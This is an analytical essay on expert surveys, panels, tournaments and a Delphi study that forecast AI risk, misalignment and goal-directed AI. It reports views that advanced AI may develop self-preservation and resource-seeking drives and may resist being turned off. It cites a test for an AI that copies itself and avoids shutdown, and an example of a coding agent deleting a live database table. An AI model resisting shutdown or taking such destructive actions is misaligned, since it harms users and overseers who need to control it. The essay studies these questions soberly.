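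In its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), AI Impacts asked about loss of control, and the answers were inconsistent. One random group of 1,321 respondents estimated the chance of "future AI advances" causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Their median was 5% and their mean 16.2%. Another group, of 661, estimated the chance that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" would cause the same outcome, and gave a median of 10% and a mean of 19.4%. Any catastrophe that follows from losing control of advanced AI is also caused by AI advances, so the second event cannot be more likely than the first.

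Naming a cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine, but the doubled median exaggerates the effect. In the first group, 47% of people gave a probability of at least 10%, compared with 51% in the second. Respondents tend to give round numbers such as 5% and 10%, so a shift of four percentage points was enough to move the median from 5% to 10%. The medians were also 5% and 10% in 2022, when each group had only about 150 people. Wording alone makes a figure such as "researchers put the risk of losing control at 10%" uncertain by at least a factor of two.

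### Russell's argument about misaligned objectives

The alignment problem is how to get AI systems to pursue what people actually want. AI Impacts asked researchers for their views on it after showing them a passage by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and author of a leading AI textbook. Russell says the danger comes from a machine's ability to make high-quality decisions, and that the machine does not need to be conscious to be dangerous.

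Russell's argument has two premises. The first is that the objective given to a system may not match human values, which are very hard to pin down. The second is that a sufficiently capable system will try to keep itself running and gather resources, because both help it complete its task. Russell adds that if a system controls *n* variables and its objective depends on only *k* of them, with *k* smaller than *n*, it will often push the others to extreme values. For example, suppose a scheduling system chooses delivery speed, fuel cost and drivers' hours, but its objective includes only speed and cost. If longer shifts make deliveries faster or cheaper, the best schedule by that objective gives drivers the longest possible shifts.

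Most respondents took this seriously. AI Impacts found that 13% of 1,322 people thought the argument described one of the most important problems in the field, 41% a very important problem and 32% a moderately important one. The remaining 14% said the problem was unimportant or not real. 57% thought it was harder than other problems in AI, and 13% thought it was easier. They were evenly split on whether to work on it now, with 31% considering this more valuable than work on other AI problems, 39% equally valuable and 30% less valuable. Someone can consistently call a problem important and hard but not urgent, particularly if they expect HLMI to be decades away. Respondents in 2022 and 2023 rated the problem as more important, more valuable to work on and harder than respondents in 2016 did.

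AI Impacts asked about the passage as a whole, so the answers don't show how many of the 54% who called it at least very important accepted each premise. The premise about objectives is familiar to people who train machine-learning models, because models sometimes satisfy their objectives in ways nobody wanted. The premise about survival and resources is the one that matters for power-seeking, and it is much more speculative. The low median for "take actions to attain power" suggests that many respondents doubted this second premise, though they may not have rejected it.

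### Whether experts know the argument

Safety researchers call Russell's second premise instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with very different final goals to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on and gathering resources, because these are useful for almost any goal. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 AI experts how well they knew this and seven other concepts. About 63% of them, and 70% of the academics, had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard of it. Only 21% knew it well or fairly well. The paper's abstract gives 21% as the share who "had heard of" the concept, which understates how widely known it is.

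Field also asked respondents to rate their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Four of them relate to goal-directed AI, some more directly than others.

| Statement | Share who agree | Mean, safety researchers | Mean, academics | Mean, industry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives" | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
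| "Self-preservation and control drives will spontaneously emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs" | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly" | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about" | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |

About half of the sample expected drives towards self-preservation, though most knew little or nothing about the concept meant to explain them. Safety researchers and academics differed only slightly on this, but far more on whether people could simply turn off a misbehaving system. If this pattern held in a larger sample, experts would disagree mainly about control, and much less about whether advanced AI will have such drives.

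The word "own" makes the statement about tools hard to interpret. A system that takes its goal from a manager and pursues it for three months is goal-directed, but a respondent could still call it a tool without goals of its own. One of Field's respondents wrote that current language models "have no intrinsic motivations or objectives", but such models could still pursue objectives that a user supplies. So not all of the 37% who agreed doubt that long-horizon, goal-directed AI is coming.

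Field concludes that experts fall into two camps, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and one that sees it as an uncontrollable agent. His evidence is that certain answers correlate. For example, people who think catastrophic risks are overstated also tend to think AI will have no goals of its own. But such correlations would be just as likely if opinion varied smoothly between the two views. Responses to the statement about tools had a standard deviation of 1.07. It would have been 2 if half the sample had strongly agreed and half had strongly disagreed, so most people were probably nearer the middle than two camps would suggest.

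### Does unfamiliarity explain scepticism?

Field suggests that experts may be sceptical about AI risk more because they do not know the safety literature than because they reject its premises. In his data, people who were more familiar with instrumental convergence were less likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated. The correlation was −0.23, so differences in familiarity account for about 5% of the variation in answers.

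Even this weak relationship may depend on a handful of people. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, and roughly 10% responded. He recruited most of his safety researchers through an AI safety fellowship he took part in. The safety researchers' average scores are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that there were only seven of them. They rated risks as less overstated than everyone else did, by about 1.7 points. If they also scored 2.5 points higher on the five-step familiarity scale, and familiarity had a standard deviation of 1.4, the gap between these seven and the others would by itself produce a correlation of about −0.19. The 2.5 and 1.4 are assumptions, but not extreme ones. People who join a safety fellowship learn its vocabulary and were probably worried about AI before they joined.

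Field randomly assigned each respondent one of four short texts. Three were warnings, including one by Russell, and the fourth was a news article that left out existential risk. Concern rose slightly after reading, but too little to rule out chance. If people were sceptical mainly because they didn't know the arguments, one would expect reading them to have some effect. But this was a weak test, because the texts were short and only 87 people got that far, about 22 per text.

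ESPAI's much larger sample points in a similar direction. Grace and colleagues found that only 10.3% of respondents had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, and 7.6% about when such machines might arrive. Those who had thought a lot or a great deal gave a median 9% chance of extinction or similar disempowerment, compared with 5% among those who had thought little. Grace and colleagues say they cannot tell whether thinking about the subject makes people more worried or worried people think about it more. They also found that 55% of the researchers surveyed believed people's concerns about future AI risks come largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research.

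For forecasts of goal-directed AI, the direction of respondents' bias matters less than the fact that few of them have thought hard about the subject. A researcher who works on image recognition knows what current methods can do, but she may not have considered power-seeking in 2043 before taking the survey. In that case her answer is a technically informed first impression, and collecting a few hundred such answers is no substitute for analysis.

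### Narrower samples

Some surveys avoid this problem by asking specialists. In 2021, Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett asked researchers in AI safety and governance to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and to divide the probability among several scenarios, including war, deliberate misuse and a superintelligent system with the wrong goals. Respondents were very uncertain about which was most likely. Their answers are hard to use as forecasts because they are conditional on a catastrophe. Someone who gives the wrong-goals scenario 40% on that condition, but thinks the chance of any AI catastrophe is 1%, gives it only 0.4% overall. The respondents had also all chosen to work on these risks.

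A 2022 survey of language-processing researchers, which Grace and colleagues summarize, had a broader sample but a vaguer question. Its 327 respondents were about 5% of the target population, and 36% of them agreed that decisions made by AI systems could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. That wording covers a badly designed automatic weapon as well as an AI that pursues a long-term plan.

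More recent polls have weaker samples. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put an adapted version of ESPAI's extinction question to the audience at a Harvard event. Before the event began, the average answer was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among ESPAI's researchers. The paper attributes the gap partly to self-selection among attendees and partly to changes in the wording and more than two years of AI progress. The small Cybernews poll of October 2026 did survey researchers, but they predicted when AGI would arrive, which does not show whether they expect systems that pursue goals over long periods.

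## Repeated expert panels and forecasting tournaments

In a 15-minute survey, a researcher who has never thought about power-seeking machines can offer little more than a first impression. The organisers of repeated panels and forecasting tournaments recruit fewer people and give them longer to think. They also word many questions so that the answers can eventually be checked against events. The main project of this kind is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the first continuous panel survey of AI experts.

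### What repetition and scoring add

AI Impacts invites a new list of authors to each round of ESPAI, so when the date for HLMI moves, some of the change may come from different people answering. LEAP's organisers go back to the same people, so they can see who changed their mind. In the spring of 2026 they repeated a question from the previous summer about how important AI will be by 2040, on a ten-level scale where credit cards are at level 7 and electricity at level 8. The Forecasting Research Institute then compared the answers of 264 experts and superforecasters who had taken part both times. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Some individual forecasts changed much more than these averages, with 15% of participants moving up by more than a full level and 11% moving down by more than a level.

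A drawback of repeating surveys is that some participants drop out. Across the first three waves, 399 experts and superforecasters completed at least one survey, so the 264 are about two-thirds of them. Those who stay are probably more interested in AI than those who drop out. Panellists can also compare their forecasts with everyone else's when the results come out, which makes their later answers less independent than answers to a single survey.

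Scoring requires questions with definite answers. If a survey asks whether AI will plan well over long periods by 2030, an optimist and a sceptic can both claim afterwards to have been right. A question about whether a model will reach a stated score on a stated benchmark leaves much less room for argument. LEAP's organisers use scoring rules designed to make honesty the best policy. One of the oldest is the Brier score, which penalises a forecast *q* by the square of its distance from the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecaster who really believes the probability is *p* expects a penalty of

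$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2$$

The expected penalty is smallest when *q* equals *p*. A forecaster who believes the probability is 30% and reports 30% expects a penalty of 0.21. If she reports 10% to sound sceptical, or 50% to sound open-minded, she expects a penalty of 0.25.

Most of the interesting questions about AI will not be answered for decades. Murphy and colleagues hope to find out whether people who forecast the next few years accurately also hold distinctive views about the long run, so that policymakers know whose long-range forecasts to trust. Nobody yet knows whether skill at short-range forecasting carries over to the long range. Superforecasters have earned their reputation by forecasting events much nearer than 2050. According to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, a 2015 study led by Barbara Mellers found that they could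 judge events 300 days away as reliably as ordinary forecasters judged events 60 days away.

### Who is on the panel and what they do

LEAP's organisers looked for the experts a policymaker would be most likely to consult. Across its first three waves, in 2025, the panel had 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. The computer scientists include ten of the 200 most-cited authors in AI. For comparison, the organisers give the same surveys to 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public.

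Only 280 of the 4,013 people on the organisers' lists (7%) completed at least one survey. Invitees could also recommend others, which helped bring the total number of respondents to 339. Staff of the leading AI laboratories made up 18% of Murphy and colleagues' original list but only 8% of respondents. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement many of whose members worry about catastrophic AI, made up 14% of that list and 28% of respondents.

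Murphy and colleagues correct for this by giving more weight to answers from under-represented groups, and report that their main results hardly change. This is a better check than ESPAI has, but it works only if the laboratory staff who replied think like those who did not. They may not, since the busiest staff are perhaps both the least likely to join and the best informed about unreleased systems.

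Each wave has five or six questions, and the organisers plan to run a wave roughly every month for at least three years. For some questions, panellists estimate the probability of an event. For quantities, such as a benchmark score, they usually give three values, which they think the result has a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of falling below. Subjects vary by wave. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) covers science and medicine, while Wave 4, reported in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, partly covers whether AI that improves AI could cause an explosion in capabilities.

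An expert receives about $167 per survey, a superforecaster $83 and a member of the public $8, plus prizes for accuracy. In the first three waves, the median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey and the median superforecaster 90. Panellists also write down their reasons, which came to 1.7 million words over those waves, and the organisers award prizes for the best. These reasons can reveal disagreements that aren't visible in the forecasts alone. When the panel forecast global catastrophes in 2026, for example, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress would leave society less time to adapt, but disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt governments to act before a very large one.

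LEAP's three-value answers also separate two kinds of uncertainty that a single median mixes together. If panellist *i* expects an average outcome of $\mu_i$, with variance $\sigma_i^2$ around it, the variance of the whole panel's combined forecast is

$$\operatorname{Var}(X) = \operatorname{mean}(\sigma_i^2) + \operatorname{Var}(\mu_i)$$

The first term measures how unsure the panellists are individually, and the second measures how much they disagree. Murphy and colleagues found that each accounts for about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts. A typical panellist is therefore quite uncertain about her own forecast, so the panel is not split into confident factions.

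The disagreements do not follow professional lines either. Murphy and colleagues found only small differences between computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists, and these were rarely statistically significant. This is surprising, because academics in the 2025 interview study of leading researchers were more sceptical of explosive growth than staff at frontier companies. However, most groups in the panel had only about 70 people, so a moderate difference could easily go undetected, and most of the industry members do not work for the five leading AI companies.

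### Dates for AGI

In Wave 8, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, experts gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, with a median date of 2050 if that happens. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

Multiplying each conditional chance by 80% gives a rough overall forecast for the experts:

| By | Chance, assuming it happens before 2100 | Overall chance |
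| --- | --- | --- |
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chances are approximate, since different people may have given the two median answers. Suppose the panel had only three experts:

| Expert | Chance of AGI before 2100 | Chance by 2050, if before 2100 | Overall chance by 2050 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 95% | 20% | 19% |
| B | 80% | 90% | 72% |
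| C | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Median | 80% | 50% | 25% |

Multiplying the medians gives 40%, but the median expert's forecast is 25%. The error disappears if the experts who are surest of AGI also expect it soonest, because the same person is then in the middle on both questions. This seems plausible for LEAP, but the institute would have to multiply each panellist's answers to check.

The experts' overall chance reaches 50% only in the late 2050s, about 15 years after ESPAI's latest date for HLMI. This is odd, because LEAP's AGI looks easier to achieve, since it excludes physical work and allows AI to fall short on a tenth of the tasks in each occupation. The dates may differ partly because LEAP includes economists and policy specialists, although they gave much the same forecasts as the computer scientists in the early waves. LEAP's question also requires a majority of the panel to agree that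 AGI has arrived, which could take years of argument and may explain part of the difference. The difference is a further reason to doubt that either date is accurate to within a decade.

### Eight-hour software tasks

Wave 8 also included questions about METR's time horizon, which are closer to long-horizon work and can be checked within a few years. Panellists forecast when a model would first achieve 80% success on software tasks that take a skilled person at least eight hours. The median answer was 2030 among experts, 2028 among superforecasters and 2037 among the public. In the first waves, superforecasters had expected slightly slower progress than experts overall, but they expected this milestone sooner than experts did, as they did with AGI.

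The panel also forecast the longest 80% horizon any model would reach by the end of 2026. When the survey opened, the record was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart at 3 hours and 6 minutes. This raised the record by 1.6 hours within three weeks of the survey opening, compared with the 1.9-hour rise the median expert had expected over just over eight months.

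The forecast was right about the direction and probably too cautious about the speed, though the final figure also depends on how METR tests models. METR warns that it may skip some models or measure them long after release. In November it also published results from much longer tasks, so a figure for the end of 2026 could reflect changes in the test as well as in the models.

The experts' two forecasts are hard to reconcile. Going from 1.5 hours in April to 3.4 in December means doubling about every seven months, the pace that Kwa and colleagues found for 50% horizons since 2019. At that pace, the horizon would pass eight hours around September 2027. Reaching eight hours only in the middle of 2030 would require each doubling after 2026 to take nearly three years. The experts may have expected progress to slow sharply, or they may have doubted that METR would still be able to measure such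 long tasks. Or they may have extended the recent trend for the December question and relied on a general impression for the later date. The first explanation would make 2030 a real prediction about AI, but the other two would make it a poor guide to when such systems will appear.

### Forecasting what the panel will think

No official statistic will show whether AGI exists. For such questions, LEAP's organisers ask panellists to predict what the panel itself will say later. In Wave 2, for instance, panellists estimated what share of LEAP's experts would agree by the end of 2030 that each item on a list was a serious cognitive limitation of the best AI systems. The organisers can check these predictions with one more survey and reward accuracy. A panellist with unusual opinions can still do well if she correctly predicts her colleagues' answers.

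The AGI question works the same way, so its 80% is a forecast that the panel will agree AGI exists. AGI could exist for years before most of the panel accepted it, or the panel could accept a system that isn't AGI. The reward also gives little incentive over such a long period, since the average expert who answered the first wave was 37 and would be 112 in 2100.

A similar question in Wave 1 led to a mistake in the published results. Panellists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI outcompetes any human software engineer and shortens years of research to days or weeks. The organisers then asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. The experts' average answer was 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow. In the original version of their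 paper, Murphy and colleagues misreported the 23% as the probability that the average expert gave to the world most closely resembling the rapid scenario.

A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), objected that a share of votes is not a probability. If an election forecaster predicts that a candidate will get 55% of the vote, the candidate's chance of winning could be 70% or 90%, not 55%.

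The objection is correct, and the difference can be large. Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress has a 10% chance. She expects 80% of the panel to recognise it if it comes, and one panellist in six to choose "rapid" even if it does not. The average share she expects is then

$$0.10 \times 0.80 + 0.90 \times 0.167 \approx 0.23$$

A panellist who gives rapid progress a 30% chance, and expects 70% of the panel to choose it if it happens and 3% if it doesn't, would also answer 23%. Some panellists may instead have simply given their own probability of rapid progress. The 23% is therefore compatible with a wide range of beliefs about AI.

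A LEAP co-author defended the design in a reply to the post, saying that it lets the organisers reward accurate answers and draws on the wisdom of the crowd. By early December 2025 the institute had corrected the text to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario. The description is now accurate, but the experts' own probabilities for the scenario are still unknown. The organisers could have asked for these as well, even though they would have no way to score them.

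The post also criticised the slow scenario as too ambitious, which might have raised everyone's expectations. Even in that scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. The post called this "nearly AGI or AGI outright", but that was an exaggeration, because the scenario limits AI's reliable performance as an assistant to well-defined tasks of an hour or less. The software standard also looks less ambitious now that OpenAI puts its agents' success rate at 35% on internal research tasks of four to eight hours, with more than four years left. The scenario's household robots, which can make coffee and load a dishwasher, may be harder to achieve. But the post was right that the organisers offered no scenario in which progress nearly stops, so a panellist who expected that had to choose "slow".

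The institute's short summaries have drawn other complaints. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) accuses the institute of leaving important qualifications out of its post on Wave 5, in which superforecasters predicted when AI would beat them at forecasting. Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it runs the network from which LEAP recruits its superforecasters.

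### Forecasts of catastrophe

LEAP's ninth wave, in May and June 2026, reused the slow and rapid scenarios, this time as assumptions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) defines a catastrophe as more than a tenth of humanity dying within five years. If progress up to 2030 is slow, the median expert gives an AI-related catastrophe a 1% chance by 2050 and a 2% chance by 2100. If it is rapid, the figures are 5% and 10%. The next wave, reported in *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, covered benefits under the same scenarios and produced no new dates for advanced AI.

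The panel also considered a much smaller disaster, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave it a 62% chance by the end of 2050 and, if it happens, an even chance that it happens by 2035, which implies roughly a 31% chance by 2035. Forecasters most often expected such a disaster to come from cyberattacks or errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. An AI that pursues a goal over months might carry out a cyberattack, but so might a criminal with a good chatbot, and AI can introduce an error into a power grid's software without pursuing any goal. These forecasts are therefore weak evidence of whether the experts expect long-horizon, goal-directed AI.

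### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The institute had put similar questions to an earlier group in 2022. According to its *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 169 superforecasters and subject experts forecast risks from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics from June to October that year. They first worked alone, then discussed the questions in separate teams of experts or superforecasters, and later joined mixed teams. The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. Because forecasts for dates as distant as 2100 could not be scored in time to award prizes, participants also predicted how others would answer those questions.

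The two groups ended far apart. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity, the figures were 12% and about 2%. LEAP's experts have since given 10% if progress is rapid and 2% if it is slow, almost the same range. The experts and superforecasters of 2022 might therefore have been imagining different speeds of progress, but LEAP's experts are different people and had four more years of evidence.

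None of these small numbers should be taken literally. The critic of LEAP's scenario question also points to an experiment that the institute published in 2023. Respondents who gave the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage had a median of 5%. Others gave it as "1 in X", after seeing examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning, and their median was 1 in 15 million. This suggests that most people have no stable number in mind for such an event. It does not explain the gap in the tournament, where both groups answered in the same format.

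Four months of argument did little to bring the experts and superforecasters together, and most participants hardly changed their views. They could earn money by persuading others but had little reason to change their own minds. The experts may also have been unusually worried from the start, because people who choose to study existential risk usually think it is high. The two groups did about equally well on the questions that had been resolved by mid-2025, so their accuracy did not settle which group was right.

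### The adversarial collaboration on AI risk

The Forecasting Research Institute then designed a second study to find out why people disagreed. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which researchers with opposing views agree on what evidence would decide between them. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* summarises the project, which brought together 22 people. The "concerned" group consisted of subject experts, and most of the sceptical group were superforecasters. Neither group moved substantially towards the other. By the end, the median concerned participant gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the median sceptic gave 0.12%.

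Participants looked for cruxes: questions with an answer by 2030 that would change their minds about 2100. The institute's published code measures how much a question matters to someone by comparing her forecast of doom with what it would be after each possible answer. In its example, Eve gives doom a 3% chance, and would still give 3% after a cyberattack that killed or injured at least a hundred people, so the question about cyberattacks is worth nothing to her. Suppose instead that she thinks such an attack has a 15% chance, and that it would raise her forecast to 8%. To be consistent, she must lower her forecast to about 2.1% if no attack happens:

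$$0.15 \times 8\% + 0.85 \times 2.1\% \approx 3\%$$

She would then expect the answer to move her forecast by about 1.5 percentage points on average.

One of the best cruxes the participants found is directly about goal-directed AI, namely whether METR or a similar group will find, before 2030, an AI that can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The participants' own estimates implied that learning the answer would close their gap of about 20 points by only about one point on average, so waiting for 2030 is unlikely to settle the argument. An expected change can be small because people are already fairly sure of the answer, or because the answer would not affect them much.

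Much of the disagreement about 2100 was about how soon things could go badly wrong, because the two groups were surprisingly close about the distant future. The median sceptic put the chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years at 30%, and the median concerned participant put it at 40%. The groups' expectations for the next few years were not very different either. Ignorance of the other side's case does not explain the gap. Matthews, a journalist who wrote about the study, points out that if it did, people would have changed their minds more after so much exposure to new information and opposing views.

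The rest of the disagreement seems to come from each side's starting assumptions. Sceptics tended to treat extinction within decades as an extraordinary claim, since humanity has survived every previous technology and large changes usually take longer than enthusiasts expect. They wanted to see dangerous behaviour in real systems before raising their estimates. Concerned participants thought that building something more capable than people was plainly dangerous, and that its makers should have to prove it safe. Evidence about the next few years does little to show which assumptions are better.

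The participants were also unlikely to change their minds, because the institute had chosen them for their disagreement, so their resistance is weak evidence about how an ordinary AI researcher would respond to the same arguments. The peer-reviewed version of the study is *Belief updating in AI-risk debates: Exploring the limits of adversarial collaboration* (2025), and its outcome was fairly typical of the method. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration* (2026), a study of scholars who had completed such projects, found that the projects most often ended with a better understanding of the problem and no clear winner. It did not include people whose collaborations had broken down, so the usual result may be worse.

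## Delphi studies and other structured group elicitation

In a Delphi study, experts answer a questionnaire alone, read an anonymous summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and then answer again. They never meet, which makes it harder for a famous or confident participant to sway the rest than in a tournament or an adversarial collaboration, where people argue with each other directly. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study in which 272 experts from 37 countries rated 24 kinds of AI risk over the five years to September 2030.

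### From one round to the next

In the first round, in September 2025, the experts gave their ratings and could add written reasons. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, so 20 points on "catastrophic" meant a 20% chance of catastrophic harm. In October the team showed them histograms of the panel's answers and anonymous comments from other panelists, then let them revise their ratings. The team repeated this in November, and 214 people (79%) completed all three rounds.

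Anonymity should reduce deference, because a junior researcher doesn't know when they are disagreeing with a celebrated professor, and people can change their answers without embarrassment. Feedback should remove disagreements caused by misreading a question or missing a relevant fact. One expert changed their scores for competition between AI developers after reading comments that attributed severe harms to cutting corners on safety, but others read the comments and kept their ratings.

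This procedure leaves several sources of error. A histogram shows where the majority is, so people can still conform to it without knowing who is in it. Experts who have read the same papers may share the same mistake, and further rounds will make them more confident in it. Agreement at the end of a Delphi study is therefore weak evidence that the answer is right.

Saeri and colleagues also pre-filled each person's earlier answers to save them time, which made it easiest to leave an answer unchanged. Their paper doesn't compare the probabilities from different rounds, so readers can't tell how much the feedback changed them. The supplement's example of feedback on severity comes from the third round only, and the experts may have had just one chance to revise those answers after seeing other people's.

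Many Delphi studies aim for consensus, but this one tested for it only in ratings of who is vulnerable to each risk and who is responsible for it. The test required at least 90% of answers to fall within one point of the median on a five-point scale. The team did not apply it to the probabilities, and reports that experts disagreed sharply about how likely catastrophic outcomes were.

### Disagreement about what counts as a goal

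The category closest to goal-directed AI is "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values", or AI misalignment for short. One expert commented on this category that by 2030 leading models should reliably complete tasks that take a software engineer 40 to 80 hours, and that this would let a misaligned system carry out a sustained cyberattack on critical infrastructure.

That forecast roughly extends the existing trend. METR put the best 80% time horizon at about three hours in May 2026. If it doubled every seven months, it would pass 40 hours in mid-2028 and 80 hours in early 2029. But "reliably" could mean a much higher success rate than 80%, and 80 hours is only two working weeks, well short of three months.

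Other experts doubted that current systems can form goals. One thought that harm would come from values that people had put into the model. Another expert replied with the example of a coding agent that deletes a table from a live database while carrying out a task for its user. In this expert's view, the agent is pursuing a goal that conflicts with its user's, even though that goal began as a step in the user's project.

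So the experts still meant different things by "goal" after reading each other's comments. Field's statement about AI tools "without their own goals or drives" had the same problem. Written feedback can reveal such a difference, but experts can keep their own definitions when they answer again.

### The figures for misalignment

The panel's average estimate of the chance of catastrophic harm from misalignment by 2030 was 9% if organisations and governments make "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts to address AI risks. This was 8 percentage points lower than the estimate under business as usual (so about 17%), in which they add no new AI-specific safeguards.

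| Risk | Experts who claimed expertise | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations | Relative reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 21.5% | 12% | 44% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21.0% | 12% | 43% |
| AI misalignment | 125 | about 17% | 9% | about 47% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 16.6% | 7% | 58% |

In relative terms, the experts expected mitigations to help about as much against misalignment as against weapons and cyberattacks, even though several of them doubted in their comments that present methods could do much about misaligned goals. Saeri and colleagues deliberately described the mitigations briefly, and they acknowledge that experts may have imagined different policies.

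Dangerous capabilities probably scored higher than misalignment partly because the category is broad. It covers deception, persuasion, hacking, weapons design and self-copying, whether the harm comes from a criminal, a misaligned system or an accident. A misaligned AI that caused a disaster by hacking would fit both categories.

The 17% sets a minimum only for forecasts of something much less demanding than long-horizon, goal-directed AI. Someone who sees a 17% chance of a catastrophe caused by AI that pursues its own goals must see at least a 17% chance that such AI will exist. But the category has no minimum horizon, and the coding agent that deletes a database would qualify. Its definition also includes systems that simply act against ethical standards.

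A Delphi study on long-horizon AI would have to ask about it directly. The organisers could ask what year an AI will first complete a three-month software migration without human help and, separately, when firms will routinely allow this. They would also need to publish the answers from every round.

### Why the probabilities are so high

The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years under business as usual. These numbers depend heavily on the definition of a catastrophe. More than a million deaths would qualify, but so would a financial loss above $100 billion, an authoritarian lock-in or a global loss of privacy. MIT FutureTech, the research group that led the study, told the experts to use the highest severity level when a risk could cause several kinds of harm, so a software failure that cost more than $100 billion would count as catastrophic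 even if it killed nobody.

The losses may not have to come from a single event. One expert argued that losses from biased AI decisions would be hard to keep below $20 billion a year, or $100 billion over five years. Another asked whether the study counted total harm or only harm that would not have happened without AI. LEAP's organisers used the same $100 billion figure to define a much smaller kind of disaster.

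Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments gave far lower probabilities, between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030. They attribute this to the tournaments' stricter threshold, such as 800 million deaths instead of one million. The highest tournament figure is about a sixtieth of the Delphi study's 21.5% for dangerous capabilities. The stricter threshold could explain much of the gap, particularly since financial losses alone can meet the Delphi study's threshold, but the two kinds of study also had different participants.

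The Delphi experts are specialists in AI risk with no measured record as forecasters. Saeri and colleagues point out that such specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters do. Some nominated themselves, and only nine worked at a frontier AI company. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the misalignment figure leaves out more than half of the panel and comes from people who were probably already worried about misalignment.

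The answer format may have raised the figures further. People who divide points among a list of options tend to give some to every option, and "catastrophic" was one of only five. Even with mitigations, the experts' average estimate of the chance of catastrophe was at least 5% for all 24 risks, including exposure to toxic content. One expert wrote that toxic content alone was unlikely to cause a catastrophe within five years. The organisers could test for this effect by asking a random half of the experts only for the chance of a catastrophe.

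It is tempting to combine the 24 risks into one alarming number. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%:

$$1 - 0.9^{18} \approx 0.85$$

But the categories overlap, so a single disaster could count under many of them. If all the risks tended to occur together, the chance could be little more than 20%. MIT Sloan's press release *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) warns against combining the figures for this reason.

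The panel's average probability of catastrophe by September 2030 under business as usual was 10% or more for 18 risks and 5% or more for the other six. Together, these averages imply that the expected number of categories producing a catastrophe is at least 2.1 out of 24, whether or not the categories overlap. This allows a rough check of the study, but an absence of catastrophes would be weak evidence against it if catastrophes tend to occur together, or if governments and companies do more than business as usual.

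### Choosing a pooling rule

The published probabilities are means of the experts' answers. Suppose three experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 1%, 10% and 50%. The mean is 20.3% and the median is 10%. A third option is the geometric mean of the odds, which Adamczewski could not use on the ESPAI curves:

$$\text{pooled odds} = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p_i}{1-p_i}\right)^{1/n}$$

The three experts' odds are 1/99, 1/9 and 1. Their geometric mean is about 0.104, which corresponds to a probability of 9.4%. Changing the lowest or the highest answer shows how differently the rules behave:

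| Answers | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1%, 10%, 50% | 20.3% | 10% | 9.4% |
| 0.01%, 10%, 50% | 20.0% | 10% | 2.2% |
| 1%, 10%, 90% | 33.7% | 10% | 17.8% |

Neither change affects the median. The geometric rule may give a confident sceptic too much influence, because few people can tell very small probabilities apart. It also fails if anyone answers 0%, since the pooled probability is then zero whatever the others answer.

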